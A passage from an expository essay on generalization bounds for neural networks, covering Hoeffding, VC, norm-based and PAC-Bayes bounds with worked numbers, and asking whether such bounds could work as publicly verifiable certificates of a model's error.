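# Nonvacuous PAC-Bayes and compression bounds as checkable certificates for neural networks

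## What a generalization bound claims and what a certificate would need

A generalization bound is a theorem that gives an upper limit on a trained model's error on new data, based on its error on data already in hand. Such bounds are needed because a training algorithm searches a large set of possible models for one that fits a collection of examples. A good fit on those examples is partly a result of the search and may not carry over to others.

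For large neural networks, most classical bounds give useless numbers, such as an error rate of at most 1,000%. PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") and compression bounds do better. PAC-Bayes bounds get looser the further training moves a model from a starting point fixed beforehand, and compression bounds get looser as the description used to rebuild the model gets longer. Since 2017, researchers have used these methods to get informative bounds for networks with millions of parameters.

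That progress suggests that a company could, in principle, publish a bound on its model's error, along with whatever an outsider needs to confirm it. This could be useful because most people who rely on large models get them from a handful of companies. *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (Ngo and Kim, 2026) points out that these people receive no guarantee that the company trained the model appropriately. Whether publishing a bound could work depends on exactly what the bound guarantees and under which conditions.

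### Risk, samples and confidence

Examples are drawn from an unknown data distribution D. Each example is a pair (x, y), where x is an input, such as a photograph, and y is the right answer, such as "cat". A model h turns x into a prediction h(x), and a loss function ℓ scores that prediction against y. Classification usually uses the zero-one loss, which is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer.

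The population risk R(h) is the expected loss of h on a fresh example from D. With zero-one loss it is simply the long-run error rate. Users care about this number, and nobody can compute it, because nobody knows D. What anyone can compute is the empirical risk R̂(h), the average loss of h on a given sample S of n examples:

R̂(h) = (1/n) · [ℓ(h(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(h(xₙ), yₙ)]

The user chooses the loss. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, gives the example of a fire alarm. A missed fire costs the owner a house worth 3,000,000 Danish kroner, while a false alarm costs 2,000 kroner for the fire brigade, so an error rate that counts both mistakes equally is of little use to the owner.

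Two assumptions connect R̂(h) to R(h). The examples in S must be independent draws from D, and new examples must come from the same D. In another of Seldin's examples, a language model trained on *The Wall Street Journal* may do far worse on Twitter. A bound computed on newspaper text does not apply to tweets.

Even with both assumptions in place, S can be unrepresentative, just as a fair coin can land heads a thousand times in a row. No theorem can exclude such a sample, so every generalization bound has a confidence parameter δ, the maximum probability of drawing a sample for which the bound fails. In its general form, the guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of S, R(h) is no larger than a quantity computable from S.

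### One model, fixed in advance

The simplest case is a single model that somebody wrote down before drawing S. Here an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963 is enough. If the loss always lies between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

Suppose the model misclassifies 3% of 10,000 photographs, and take δ = 0.01. Then ln(1/δ) is 4.61, dividing by 20,000 gives 0.00023, and the square root is 0.015. Adding this margin to the 3% gives a true error rate of at most 4.5%, with 99% confidence. Tightening δ to one in a million only raises the margin from 1.5 to 2.6 percentage points. Halving the margin at the same δ takes four times as many photographs.

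The margin also scales with the range of the loss. The fire alarm's loss runs from 0 to 3,000,000 kroner, so the same 10,000 examples leave a margin of about 45,000 kroner per prediction.

To prove the bound, let Z = n(R(h) − R̂(h)), the amount by which the risk exceeds its sample average, times n. For any λ > 0, Z reaches nε exactly when exp(λZ) reaches exp(λnε). By Markov's inequality (a nonnegative quantity reaches t with probability at most its mean divided by t), the probability of this is at most the mean of exp(λZ) divided by exp(λnε). Because the examples are independent, that mean is a product of n factors, and for losses between 0 and 1 each factor is at most exp(λ²/8). The probability is therefore at most exp(nλ²/8 − λnε), which is smallest at λ = 4ε, where it equals exp(−2nε²). Setting that equal to δ and solving for ε gives the square root above. Without independence the product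 step fails, and Seldin notes that for some dependent examples the average never converges to its expected value.

R(h) is a fixed number and only the sample S is random, so the result does not mean that R(h) is probably small. The inequality is true for at least 99 out of 100 samples. For the rest it may be false, and someone who has only the sample cannot tell which case applies.

### A model chosen by looking at the sample

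Hoeffding's inequality can fail badly for trained models, because they are not fixed in advance. In an example from Seldin, a university has 2n students, and the task is to predict from a student's ID number whether their birthday falls on an even or an odd date. The sample gives the birthdays of n students, picked at random. The candidate models cover every possible assignment of "even" or "odd" to ID numbers, so at least one fits the whole sample and has an empirical risk of zero. An algorithm that picks such a model still has an expected error rate of at least 25%, because the sample covers at most half the students and predictions for the rest are guesses. With n = 10,000, Hoeffding's inequality would have put the limit on the error rate at 1.5%.

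The proof fails because the model now depends on the examples used to test it. Replacing one student in the sample can change which model the algorithm picks, so the losses on S are no longer distributed like losses on new students.

At δ = 0.01, any one fixed model has up to a 1% chance that its empirical risk on S is more than 1.5 points below its true risk. Among 1,000 candidates there may be ten such models on average, and an algorithm that minimizes empirical risk will tend to select one of them.

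The counting also suggests the repair. The union bound is the elementary fact that the probability of at least one of several events is no more than the sum of their probabilities, whether or not the events are independent. Let H be a finite set of candidate models, with |H| members, and allow each member a failure probability of δ/|H| instead of δ. The chance that S misleads about any of them is then at most δ in total. Putting δ/|H| into Hoeffding's inequality gives, with probability at least 1 − δ and for every h in H at once,

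R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √( (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

Searching H widens the margin through the term ln|H|, which grows slowly with the number of candidates. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.01, choosing among 1,000 models raises the margin from 1.5 to 2.4 points, and choosing among a million raises it to 3.0. For the students, H has 2²ⁿ members, so the margin is at least √(ln 2), or 83%. That is consistent with a true error of 25%, but a coin flip would have a lower error than 83%. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) states that the class of candidates has to be "simple", a condition that Hoeffding's inequality alone does not include.

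The formula also applies to neural networks because computers store weights at finite precision, which allows only finitely many networks for a given architecture (*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, 2023).

The inequality holds for every member of H at once, so it applies however h was chosen, even if the training algorithm is secret, badly designed or found h by luck. This makes such bounds attractive for checking other people's models. All that matters is that H was fixed before anyone looked at S.

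### Vacuous and nonvacuous bounds

An error rate cannot exceed 100%, so a bound of 100% or more is true of every model and carries no information. Such a bound is called vacuous, and anything lower is nonvacuous.

In *Bound to Disagree*, Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) computed both vacuous and nonvacuous bounds for the same network, a ResNet18 image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. A bound based on the size of the network's weights came to 3.8 × 10²¹ percent. For the second bound, they trained a simpler network, bounded its error, and added a limit on how often the two networks disagree, which they measured on extra unlabeled photographs. One version of this method gave a bound of 35%, about six times the original network's 5.84% error on test images.

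The 100% threshold is also lenient. Random guessing among ten classes is wrong 90% of the time, so a third bound in the same comparison, at 90.6%, was nonvacuous but no better than chance. Bazinet and colleagues call bounds that beat chance "non-trivial".

Loose bounds are common. In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, Dziugaite and Roy (2017) reported what they believed were the first nonvacuous bounds for trained networks with more parameters than training examples. On a two-class version of a handwritten-digit task, they bounded the error at 16–22%, while the error measured on held-out examples was around 3%. They wanted to explain why such networks generalize at all, and a bound of about 20% is a real achievement for that purpose, but a customer deciding whether to rely on the network would want the 3% figure.

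### Prover and verifier

Theoretical computer scientists have a standard framework for checking claims from someone who has more resources and may be dishonest. A prover makes the claim, and a verifier with less data or computing power checks it and accepts or rejects it. *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2020) brought this framework to learning. In one of its scenarios, a client pays a company to train a neural network on a large server farm, using data the client does not have, and then wants to know whether the network is any good.

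Cryptography already offers ways to prove that a computation ran as promised. Goldwasser and colleagues argue that such a proof would not show the client that the model is good, because the company may have used skewed data, and even a faultless training run on good data can produce a poor model. The client needs a proof about the quality of the trained model. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) reports that work on verifiable machine learning has mostly dealt with proving computations, and much less with statistical guarantees about models.

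A proof system needs two properties. Completeness means that true claims can be proved: an honest prover who follows the procedure gets the verifier to accept, with high probability. Soundness means that false claims rarely get through: whatever the prover does, the verifier accepts a false claim with only a small probability. Soundness has to cover every possible prover, including one with unlimited computing power. For the claim "R(h) is at most 5%", soundness would mean that a model with a 20% error rate almost never passes. (Goldwasser and colleagues mainly study a more demanding claim, PAC verification, in which the model must be nearly as good as the best one in a stated class.)

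In many such proofs, the verifier asks questions and the prover answers. Ngo and Kim object that both parties have to be online together, and that the prover may have to redo demanding work for each new verifier. A company might agree to do this once, with one auditor, but everybody else would then have to trust that auditor. The alternative is a certificate, a single package of data that the prover publishes and any verifier can check alone. A generalization bound looks well suited to this role, because the prover can publish h, H, S and δ, and the verifier can redo the arithmetic.

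### Three tests for a bound offered as a certificate

To be informative, a bound must at least be nonvacuous. It should also beat chance and be low enough to affect what the user does. A bound of 35% doesn't help a buyer who can tolerate 10% errors, even if the model's actual error rate is 6%.

Checking a certificate should take much less data or computation than training, or the verifier might as well train a model. A scheme can reduce one without reducing the other. Ngo and Kim construct certificates for algorithms that make k queries to the data in sequence, each depending on the earlier answers. The best learning methods need a number of examples that grows roughly with √k, while their verifier needs a number that grows only with log k. For a million queries, ignoring constants, that is 1,000 examples versus about 14. But their verifier also has to retrace the algorithm's steps, so it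 takes roughly as long to run as the original algorithm, which would mean months for a model that took months to train.

A certificate must be sound even when a dishonest prover controls everything the verifier does not. A generalization bound alone does not guarantee this. The 1 − δ in the bound is a probability over the draw of S, and the theorem assumes that H was fixed before the draw and that nobody tampered with either.

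In the student example, a dishonest prover could build a model that memorizes 10,000 birthdays, then claim that H only ever contained that model. Then ln|H| and the empirical risk are both zero, and the formula gives an error rate of at most 1.5%, although the true rate is around 25%. A verifier who repeats the calculation will find no mistake in it. The prover lied about fixing H before S was drawn, and arithmetic on the published numbers can't detect that. The prover could also cheat without lying about H, by privately drawing several hundred samples and publishing the one on which a bad model happens to look good. This works because δ covers only a single draw.

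## Why bounds based on model size say nothing about large networks

For a neural network, the union bound over a finite set H gives a margin too large to be useful. A typical image classifier has about ten million weights. At 32 bits per weight, H has 2^320,000,000 members, so ln|H| is about 222 million. With 50,000 training images, the margin is √(222,000,000 / 100,000), or about 4,700%.

Much of that count is redundant. Two networks with slightly different weights usually classify all 50,000 images the same way, but the formula counts them separately. In 1971 Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis showed how to count the different ways a class of models can label the data instead of counting the models themselves, which also made the method work for infinite classes of models.

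### Shattering and the VC dimension

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) uses the example of predicting whether a mango is good from its color and softness. Each mango is a point in a square. One simple kind of model draws a straight line across the square and labels everything on one side "good". There are infinitely many such lines, but they can label any given batch of mangoes in only a limited number of ways.

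Three mangoes that don't lie in a row have eight possible labelings, and some line produces each of them. Any four mangoes have at least one labeling that no line can produce. If one mango lies inside the triangle formed by the others, no line separates it from all three. If the four form a quadrilateral, no line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other pair.

A class of models shatters a set of points if its members produce every possible labeling of that set. The VC dimension d of the class is the size of the largest set it shatters. For lines in a square, d = 3. The class in the birthday example shatters the set of 2n students, so d = 2n.

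Let Π(n) be the largest number of different labelings that H produces on any n points. One standard form of the VC bound is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every h in H satisfies

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √( 2 ln Π(n) / n ) + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

The proof compares S with a second, hypothetical sample of the same size. A model that looks misleadingly good on S will usually do worse on the second sample. This comparison depends only on the model's answers on the two samples, so the proof only needs to count those answers.

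Π(n) equals 2ⁿ for n up to d. For larger n, it grows much more slowly and never exceeds (en/d)ᵈ, where e ≈ 2.718. For lines, 10,000 mangoes and δ = 0.01, the two square roots add up to about 9 percentage points, even though H is infinite.

This kind of guarantee, which covers every member of H at once, is called uniform convergence. Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved that a class has this property for every data distribution exactly when its VC dimension is finite. Neural networks of a fixed size have a finite VC dimension, but it is very large.

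### Ten million weights and 50,000 images

Most modern networks use piecewise-linear units, such as the ReLU, which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, studied the largest VC dimension d(W, L) that such a network can have with W weights and L layers. They proved that, for some constants c and C,

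c · W L log(W/L) ≤ d(W, L) ≤ C · W L log W

The dimension can exceed the number of weights because one weight can store many labels. In the construction behind the lower bound, the binary digits of a single weight encode a list of labels, and later layers extract the digits one block at a time. More layers can extract more digits, which is why the bound includes the factor L.

For ten million weights and 20 layers, W L log₂ W is about 4.7 billion. The constants are unknown and the theorem allows weights of unlimited precision, so this is only an order of magnitude. (With 32-bit weights d cannot exceed 320 million, since shattering d points takes at least 2ᵈ different models.)

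*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) gives a construction that avoids the unknown constants. A two-layer ReLU network can produce any labeling of n points with 2n weights plus one for each input value. A color photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 input values, so about 103,000 weights are enough for 50,000 such photographs. Ten million weights are enough for about five million.

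Π(50,000) is therefore 2 to the power of 50,000 for that network. The first square root in the VC bound is then √(2 ln 2), or 118%, before adding the empirical risk and the confidence term. This term stays at 118% for any sample of up to five million images. With d at five million, it takes about 27 million images to bring the bound below 100% and more than 8 billion to bring the margin down to ten percentage points.

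Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) observe in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that measures like the VC dimension scale with the number of parameters and often give trivial bounds for language models too.

### The random-label experiments

The VC dimension describes the functions a network could represent, but training might never reach most of them. Zhang and colleagues tested this a decade ago. They replaced the label of each of the 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10 with a random one, then trained standard image classifiers on them with the usual settings.

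The networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly. An Inception network with 1.65 million weights reached 100% accuracy on the training set but only 9.78% on test images, which is no better than chance. When trained on the true labels, the same network also reached 100% on the training set, but 85.75% on test images. Training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer. On ImageNet, a larger collection with 1,000 classes, a network fitted more than 95% of about a million random labels.

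On the relabeled photographs, the training error is zero and the true error is 90%, so a valid bound needs a margin of at least 90 points. If the margin depends only on the class of networks, the number of examples and δ, it must be just as large for the true labels, because none of those have changed. Such a bound can't certify an error below 90% for the network trained on the true labels, even though the gap between its training and test error was only 14 points.

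The argument also applies to uniform stability, which measures how much the loss can change when one training example is replaced by another. Zhang and colleagues point out that uniform stability is a property of the training algorithm alone, so it does not depend on the labels.

Size is not even a rough guide to which network will have the lower test error. In the same experiments, a fully connected network with 1.74 million weights had a test error of about 48%, while the slightly smaller Inception network had a test error of 14%.

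The usual precautions against overfitting do not explain why the network generalizes either. Without random cropping of the images and weight decay (a penalty on large weights), Inception's test accuracy fell only from 89% to 86%. The experiments do not rule out bounds that depend on the labels or on the weights that training found. Those weights differ between the true and the random labels, so a bound that uses them could be small for the true labels and large for the random ones.

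### Rademacher complexity and weight norms

Rademacher complexity takes account of the actual inputs, which the VC dimension ignores. Give each input xᵢ in the sample a random label σᵢ, +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the models also answer +1 or −1. The Rademacher complexity of H on the sample is

E[ max over h in H of (1/n) · (σ₁h(x₁) + … + σₙh(xₙ)) ]

where E denotes the average over the random labels. It is 0 for a single fixed model and 1 for a class that can fit every labeling. For two-class problems it takes the place of the first square root in the VC bound, with a slightly larger confidence term. The random-label experiments come close to measuring it directly. Zhang and colleagues conclude that it is approximately 1 for many networks, and a margin of 1 is 100%.

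It may be enough to count a smaller class, the networks with moderate weights, because training starts from small weights and may never reach the networks that memorize. Norm-based bounds follow this idea. *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (Yi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) starts from a well-known version in which the margin grows with the product of the layers' spectral norms. A layer's spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch an input. The margin also shrinks as the network becomes more confident, meaning that the correct class's score leads the runner-up's by more.

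Norm-based bounds become very large because they multiply together the most that each layer can stretch its input. Twenty layers that can each stretch an input threefold contribute a factor of 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion. Bazinet and colleagues obtained a norm-based bound of about 10²¹ percent and another of about 10⁸ percent.

A huge bound might still be useful for comparing networks if it fell when the test error fell. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, checked this with a five-layer network trained on handwritten digits, one example at a time. As the training set size n grew, the test error fell in proportion to n^−0.43, while two norm-based bounds rose at least as fast as n^0.68. At those rates, sixteen times as much data cuts the error by 70% and multiplies each bound by more than six. The bounds rose because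 the weights move further from their starting point when there is more data to fit. The bounds behaved better with larger training batches.

*Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) compared more than 40 complexity measures on over 10,000 networks. Some measures failed badly, while others looked promising. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) reexamined 24 measures and found that each always predicted the wrong direction of change in at least one experimental setting. Work on norm-based bounds continues, and Yi and colleagues derive tighter ones by taking into account that a network is more sensitive to some weights than to others.

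### A case where the smallest possible class is still too large

One could shrink H until it holds only the models that a given algorithm produces on typical samples from D, but no further without leaving out some of those models. Nagarajan and Kolter built an example in which even this class gives a nearly vacuous bound, although the algorithm learns almost perfectly.

Each input in the example has two parts, x₁ and x₂. x₁ is short and encodes the label y, which is +1 or −1. x₂ is Gaussian noise with far more dimensions than there are training examples, scaled so that its squared length is about 32. A linear classifier starts with all weights at zero and takes one training step, which sets the weights to the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label. The classifier predicts the sign of its output, and the weights on x₁ contribute 4y to that output.

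The noise part of the weights is the sum of all the training noise. A fresh input's noise is almost perpendicular to that sum, so it adds almost nothing to the output, which stays near 4y, and the classifier is right. A training input's noise matches its own copy in the sum and adds about 32y, for a total of about 36y. Flipping the sign of the noise in every training input while keeping the labels changes the output to about 4y − 32y = −28y, so the classifier gets all of these examples wrong.

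Gaussian noise is symmetric, so the flipped sample S′ is as likely as S. Uniform convergence lets us discard a fraction δ of all samples as unrepresentative, but the discarded set must be the same for every model. If δ is at most 1/4, at least half of all samples are kept along with their flipped versions. The model trained on such an S has a true error near 0% but an error of 100% on S′. A uniform convergence bound must limit the gap between R and R̂ for every model on every kept sample, including this model on S′, so the bound must be close to 100%.

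Nagarajan and Kolter found the same thing in an actual neural network. They trained a two-layer ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units to tell apart points on two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1. Its test error fell steadily as the training set grew. But when they moved every training point to the other sphere and switched its label, the trained network misclassified every moved point.

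*On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) explains that uniform convergence can be necessary for learning under every distribution and still fail to explain why one algorithm generalizes on one distribution. This is consistent with Vapnik and Chervonenkis's theorem.

The result has limits, some of which Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge. It may not hold when training includes explicit regularization such as weight decay. It also concerns two-sided bounds, which limit how far R can be from R̂ in either direction. Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro (2020), in *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning*, argue that this makes the failure fairly harmless, because it comes from pairing a good model with a sample that makes it look bad. A certificate only has to rule out the opposite error, a bad model that looks good. But Zhou and colleagues agree that existing proofs essentially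 control both sides.

They also show that a form of uniform convergence still works in a similar setting, a regression problem with many irrelevant inputs. The worst gap between R and R̂ grows without limit over all predictors with small enough weights. But if we consider only those that also fit the training data exactly, the worst gap stays small enough to show that the smallest-weight solution approaches the best possible error.

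*In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy, 2019) avoids the problem by bounding a surrogate model instead. The surrogate carries less information about the sample, so uniform convergence can work for it. In the linear example, setting the noise weights to zero gives such a surrogate. Bazinet and colleagues later used the same approach for their image classifier.

Nagarajan and Kolter show that, in their examples, PAC-Bayes bounds for the original classifier are also nearly vacuous. They suspect that other researchers got good bounds by compressing the network or adding randomness to it, which would remove the equivalent of the noise weights.

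### What no formula can do for every distribution

*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) proves a limit on any formula that estimates the true error using only the sample S, the trained model h and the class H. If H has a large VC dimension d and S has at most d/2 examples, every such formula misses the true error by about 12.5 percentage points or more in many cases, even if some model in H is perfect.

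In the birthday example, one person fits the n known birthdays and guesses the rest, for an expected error of 25%. Another already knows all 2n birthdays and submits a perfect model. Both models fit the sample, and the first person could have guessed any model the second might submit. A formula that uses only h and S must therefore give the same value in both cases, and that value must be at least 12.5 points away from either 0% or 25%. A bound that is valid for the guesser is therefore loose for the person who knew all the birthdays.

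Adding the training algorithm that produced h as an input to the formula helps, but not always. Gastpar and colleagues consider parity functions, which indicate whether a fixed subset of the input bits contains an odd number of ones. Any two of these functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs. With fewer examples than input bits, several parity functions fit the sample, so an algorithm that learns some of them well must favor those. Its error is then 0% if it favors the right one and 50% otherwise, and often the sample isn't enough to tell which. For a natural family of such algorithms, every formula's estimate of the error is off by at least 25 percentage points with a probability of at least 14%, averaged over the possible target functions. In a version with 11 labels, the estimate is off by about 45 points with a probability of more than 40%.

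Parity functions are an artificial task, though some networks can learn them. Gastpar and colleagues acknowledge that it is debatable how far their theorems apply to the bounds people use in practice. The theorems do not show that any particular bound is loose for a particular network. They also do not cover tests on separate validation data, which use information beyond h and S.

Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proved in *Which Algorithms Have Tight Generalization Bounds?* that tight bounds do exist for algorithms whose loss changes little when several training examples are removed. But that stability depends on both the algorithm and the data distribution, and a verifier who receives only a finished model can observe neither.

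### What a useful bound has to exploit

Gastpar and colleagues recommend that every proposed bound state the distributions or algorithms for which it is meant to be tight. The requirement for a certificate is weaker, because it must be valid for every distribution but tight only for the model being certified.

In the birthday example, the person who knew all the answers could have proved it by publishing the model before anyone drew the sample. Hoeffding's inequality for a single fixed model would then have applied, with its small margin. The model and the sample are the same as before, and the only difference is that the person committed to the model in advance.

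We can't name a trained network's exact weights before training, but we can commit to a preference among models. The union bound gave every model in H an equal share of δ, but the shares can be unequal as long as we fix them before seeing S and they add up to no more than δ. Models with larger shares then get smaller margins. Sterkenburg and colleagues describe a classical version of this, structural risk minimization, which arranges models into classes of increasing complexity and penalizes each model according to the simplest class that contains it. They also warn that calling an individual model "simple" after the fact, because its weights are small or its description is short, provides no guarantee without a supporting theorem.

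The size of the bound depends on which network training produces. If training on real photographs produces a network that already had a large share of δ, the margin is small, and anyone can calculate it afterwards. On randomly labeled photographs, the same calculation must give a bound of about 90% or more, except on the rare samples that δ allows for.

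## How PAC-Bayes bounds work

Giving each model its own share of δ works badly for a network with hundreds of thousands of weights, because each exact setting of the weights gets a tiny share. PAC-Bayes bounds, which David McAllester introduced in the late 1990s, instead cover a whole region of similar networks, whose combined share can be sizable even if each network's share is tiny.

### Prior, posterior and randomized classifier

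The prior P is a probability distribution over models, fixed without looking at S. The posterior Q is a second distribution, usually learned by training on S. For neural networks both are typically Gaussian, so each weight has a mean and a standard deviation instead of a single value. The names come from Bayesian statistics, but PAC-Bayes bounds don't use Bayes's rule. Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2020) stress in *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks* that the prior is only a reference distribution and that nothing restricts the posterior.

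The bound applies to a randomized classifier, which draws a fresh network from Q for every input and returns that network's answer. Its population risk R(Q) is the average of R(h) over networks drawn from Q, and its empirical risk R̂(Q) is the same average of R̂(h). The bound does not cover the single network at the center of Q, which could in principle have higher risk. It does imply a bound for a majority vote over Q. The vote's error is at most 2R(Q), because whenever the vote is wrong, a random draw from Q is wrong with probability at least one half.

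The KL divergence measures how far Q has moved from P:

KL(Q‖P) = E[ ln( Q(h) / P(h) ) ], averaged over h drawn from Q

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero if Q equals P. If Q is the prior cut down to a region with prior probability p, the divergence is ln(1/p), so a region with 1% of the prior costs 4.6 nats. (If the region shrinks to one model, this is the price of that model's share in the union bound.)

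For Gaussians with independent weights, the total is a sum over the weights. A weight with mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀ under the prior, and μ and σ under the posterior, contributes

½ · [ (μ − μ₀)²/σ₀² + σ²/σ₀² − 1 − ln(σ²/σ₀²) ]

Moving the mean of a weight's Gaussian distribution by one prior standard deviation adds half a nat to the KL divergence. Narrowing the standard deviation to a tenth of its prior value adds 1.8 nats. Doing that to all 471,000 weights of a modest network adds about 850,000 nats, far too many for a useful bound from a sample of 55,000 images. A good bound therefore requires a network that stays accurate when most of its weights are noisy.

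### From Hoeffding's proof to the PAC-Bayes theorem

The proof of Hoeffding's inequality bounds the mean of exp(λZ(h)) over samples by exp(nλ²/8) for a fixed model h, where Z(h) = n(R(h) − R̂(h)). The PAC-Bayes proof needs one more step because the posterior depends on the sample.

That ingredient is the change of measure inequality, due to Monroe Donsker and Srinivasa Varadhan. For any function φ of the model,

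E_Q[φ(h)] ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln E_P[exp(φ(h))]

where the subscripts name the distribution that h comes from. To see why, subtract KL(Q‖P) from the left side, which leaves the average under Q of ln(exp(φ(h)) · P(h)/Q(h)). An average of logarithms is at most the logarithm of the average, and averaging exp(φ(h)) · P(h)/Q(h) under Q gives at most E_P[exp(φ(h))]. Q now appears on the right side only through the KL divergence. The remaining term depends on P, which nobody chose by looking at S.

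With φ(h) = λZ(h), the exponential moment is E_P[exp(λZ(h))], which depends on the sample. We bound its mean over all samples. Because P is the same for every sample, we can swap the order of averaging and average over samples first. For each fixed model, that average is at most exp(nλ²/8), so the overall mean is too.

By Markov's inequality, the exponential moment exceeds its mean by a factor of 1/δ or more with probability at most δ. On all other samples,

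R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ) ) / (λn) + λ/8

for every Q at once. Markov's inequality concerned only P and S, so training can search through posteriors as long as it likes without using up any more of δ. The drawback is λ. Its best value depends on the KL divergence, which is unknown until training ends, but the proof needs λ fixed beforehand.

### Three forms of the bound

A different φ removes λ. For two error rates q and p, the binary KL divergence is

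kl(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

Take φ(h) = n · kl(R̂(h)‖R(h)). Andreas Maurer showed in 2004 that the mean of exp(φ(h)) over samples is at most 2√n for a fixed model with losses between 0 and 1. The same steps, plus the convexity of kl, then give the form that John Langford and Matthias Seeger first proved in 2001 with a slightly larger constant:

kl( R̂(Q) ‖ R(Q) ) ≤ ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ) ) / n

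Binary KL inversion turns this inequality into an upper bound on R(Q). If c is the right side, the bound is the largest p for which kl(R̂(Q)‖p) is at most c. This p has no simple formula, but kl increases as p rises above R̂(Q), so a computer can approximate the bound iteratively. Dziugaite and Roy use five steps of Newton's method.

McAllester's form avoids the inversion. Pinsker's inequality states that kl(q‖p) is at least 2(p − q)², and solving for R(Q) gives

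R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + √( ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ) ) / 2n )

This looks like the union bound with the KL divergence in place of ln|H|.

Olivier Catoni's form, from 2007, uses a constant C > 0 that someone must fix before seeing S. It comes from φ(h) = −n ln(1 − (1 − e^(−C))R(h)) − nC·R̂(h), whose exponential has a mean of at most 1:

R(Q) ≤ [ 1 − exp( −C·R̂(Q) − ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ) ) / n ) ] / ( 1 − e^(−C) )

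One of Dziugaite and Roy's networks makes a good test case. Its randomized version has an empirical risk of 2.8% on 55,000 images and a KL divergence of 5,144 nats. With δ = 0.025, the formulas give:

| Form | Bound on R(Q) |
|---|---|
| McAllester | 24.4% |
| Langford–Seeger–Maurer, by inversion | 16.1% |
| Catoni, C = 1 | 18.1% |
| Catoni, C = 2 | 16.1% |
| Catoni, C = 5 | 21.0% |

McAllester's form gives a bound eight points looser than inversion because Pinsker's inequality is loose when errors are rare. If the empirical risk were zero, the gap would be wider, with bounds of 8.9% from inversion and 21.6% from McAllester's form. Catoni's form with the best C is slightly tighter than inversion because it has ln(1/δ) in place of ln(2√n/δ), but this removes only six nats out of more than 5,000. A bad guess for C loosens the bound by far more. Inversion needs no guess, so a verifier has one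 less choice to check. McAllester's and Catoni's forms are easier to minimize during training because they are explicit formulas.

### Why the prior may be wrong

The derivation uses the prior's independence from S only once, to change the order of averaging. It does not assume that the prior favors good models or that anyone believes in it. A poorly chosen prior leads to a large KL divergence and a loose bound, but the bound still holds. In contrast, a Bayesian posterior probability can be badly wrong when the prior is.

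In Dziugaite and Roy's experiment with random labels, for example, the network had to move so far from the prior to fit the labels that the KL divergence reached 201,131 nats. McAllester's margin is then 135%, which is correct, because the network's error on new images was about 50%, but useless, because an error rate can't exceed 100%.

A prior that depends on S can make the bound false, just as choosing H after seeing the sample did in the birthday example. The equivalent here is using a network that has memorized S as both prior and posterior, which makes the KL divergence zero.

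### The first modern nonvacuous bounds

Langford and Rich Caruana applied PAC-Bayes to neural networks in 2001, but only to networks with two hidden units, trained on a few hundred examples. They measured how far each weight could move before the training error rose, and set that weight's posterior standard deviation to match. In a large network, almost any single weight can change without consequence, so this measurement gives little information about the effect of changing them all together.

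Dziugaite and Roy used gradient descent to find the posterior. They first trained a network in the usual way to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. Then they put a Gaussian around the trained weights and adjusted its means and standard deviations to minimize the bound. The zero-one loss provides no useful gradient, because tiny changes in the weights rarely change any answer, so they replaced it with a smooth loss that is always at least as large. They used McAllester's form of the bound during this optimization, then computed the final number with the zero-one loss and binary KL inversion.

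Dziugaite and Roy centered the prior on the network's random initial weights, which is allowed because those weights do not depend on the training images. They report much better bounds than with a prior centered on zero. The random initial weights help because a network with 600 hidden units has 600! equivalent versions that differ only in the order of those units. A prior centered on zero favors none of these versions, so settling on one increases the KL divergence between the posterior and the prior, which loosens the bound. The initial weights already favor some orderings, and training apparently doesn't undo this.

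No single prior variance suited every network, and they wanted to choose the variance after training. They fixed an infinite list of candidates in advance, 0.1 · e^(−j/100) for j = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and gave the j-th candidate a share of 6/(π²j²) of δ, so that the shares add up to exactly δ. Choosing a variance near the one where they started the search adds about 12 nats, which is negligible next to 5,144.

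There was one more obstacle. R̂(Q) is an average over infinitely many networks, so nobody can compute it exactly. Dziugaite and Roy drew 150,000 networks from Q and averaged their errors on the training images. The true average could be somewhat higher than this Monte Carlo estimate, but with probability at least 1 − δ′,

kl( estimate ‖ R̂(Q) ) ≤ ln(2/δ′) / 150,000

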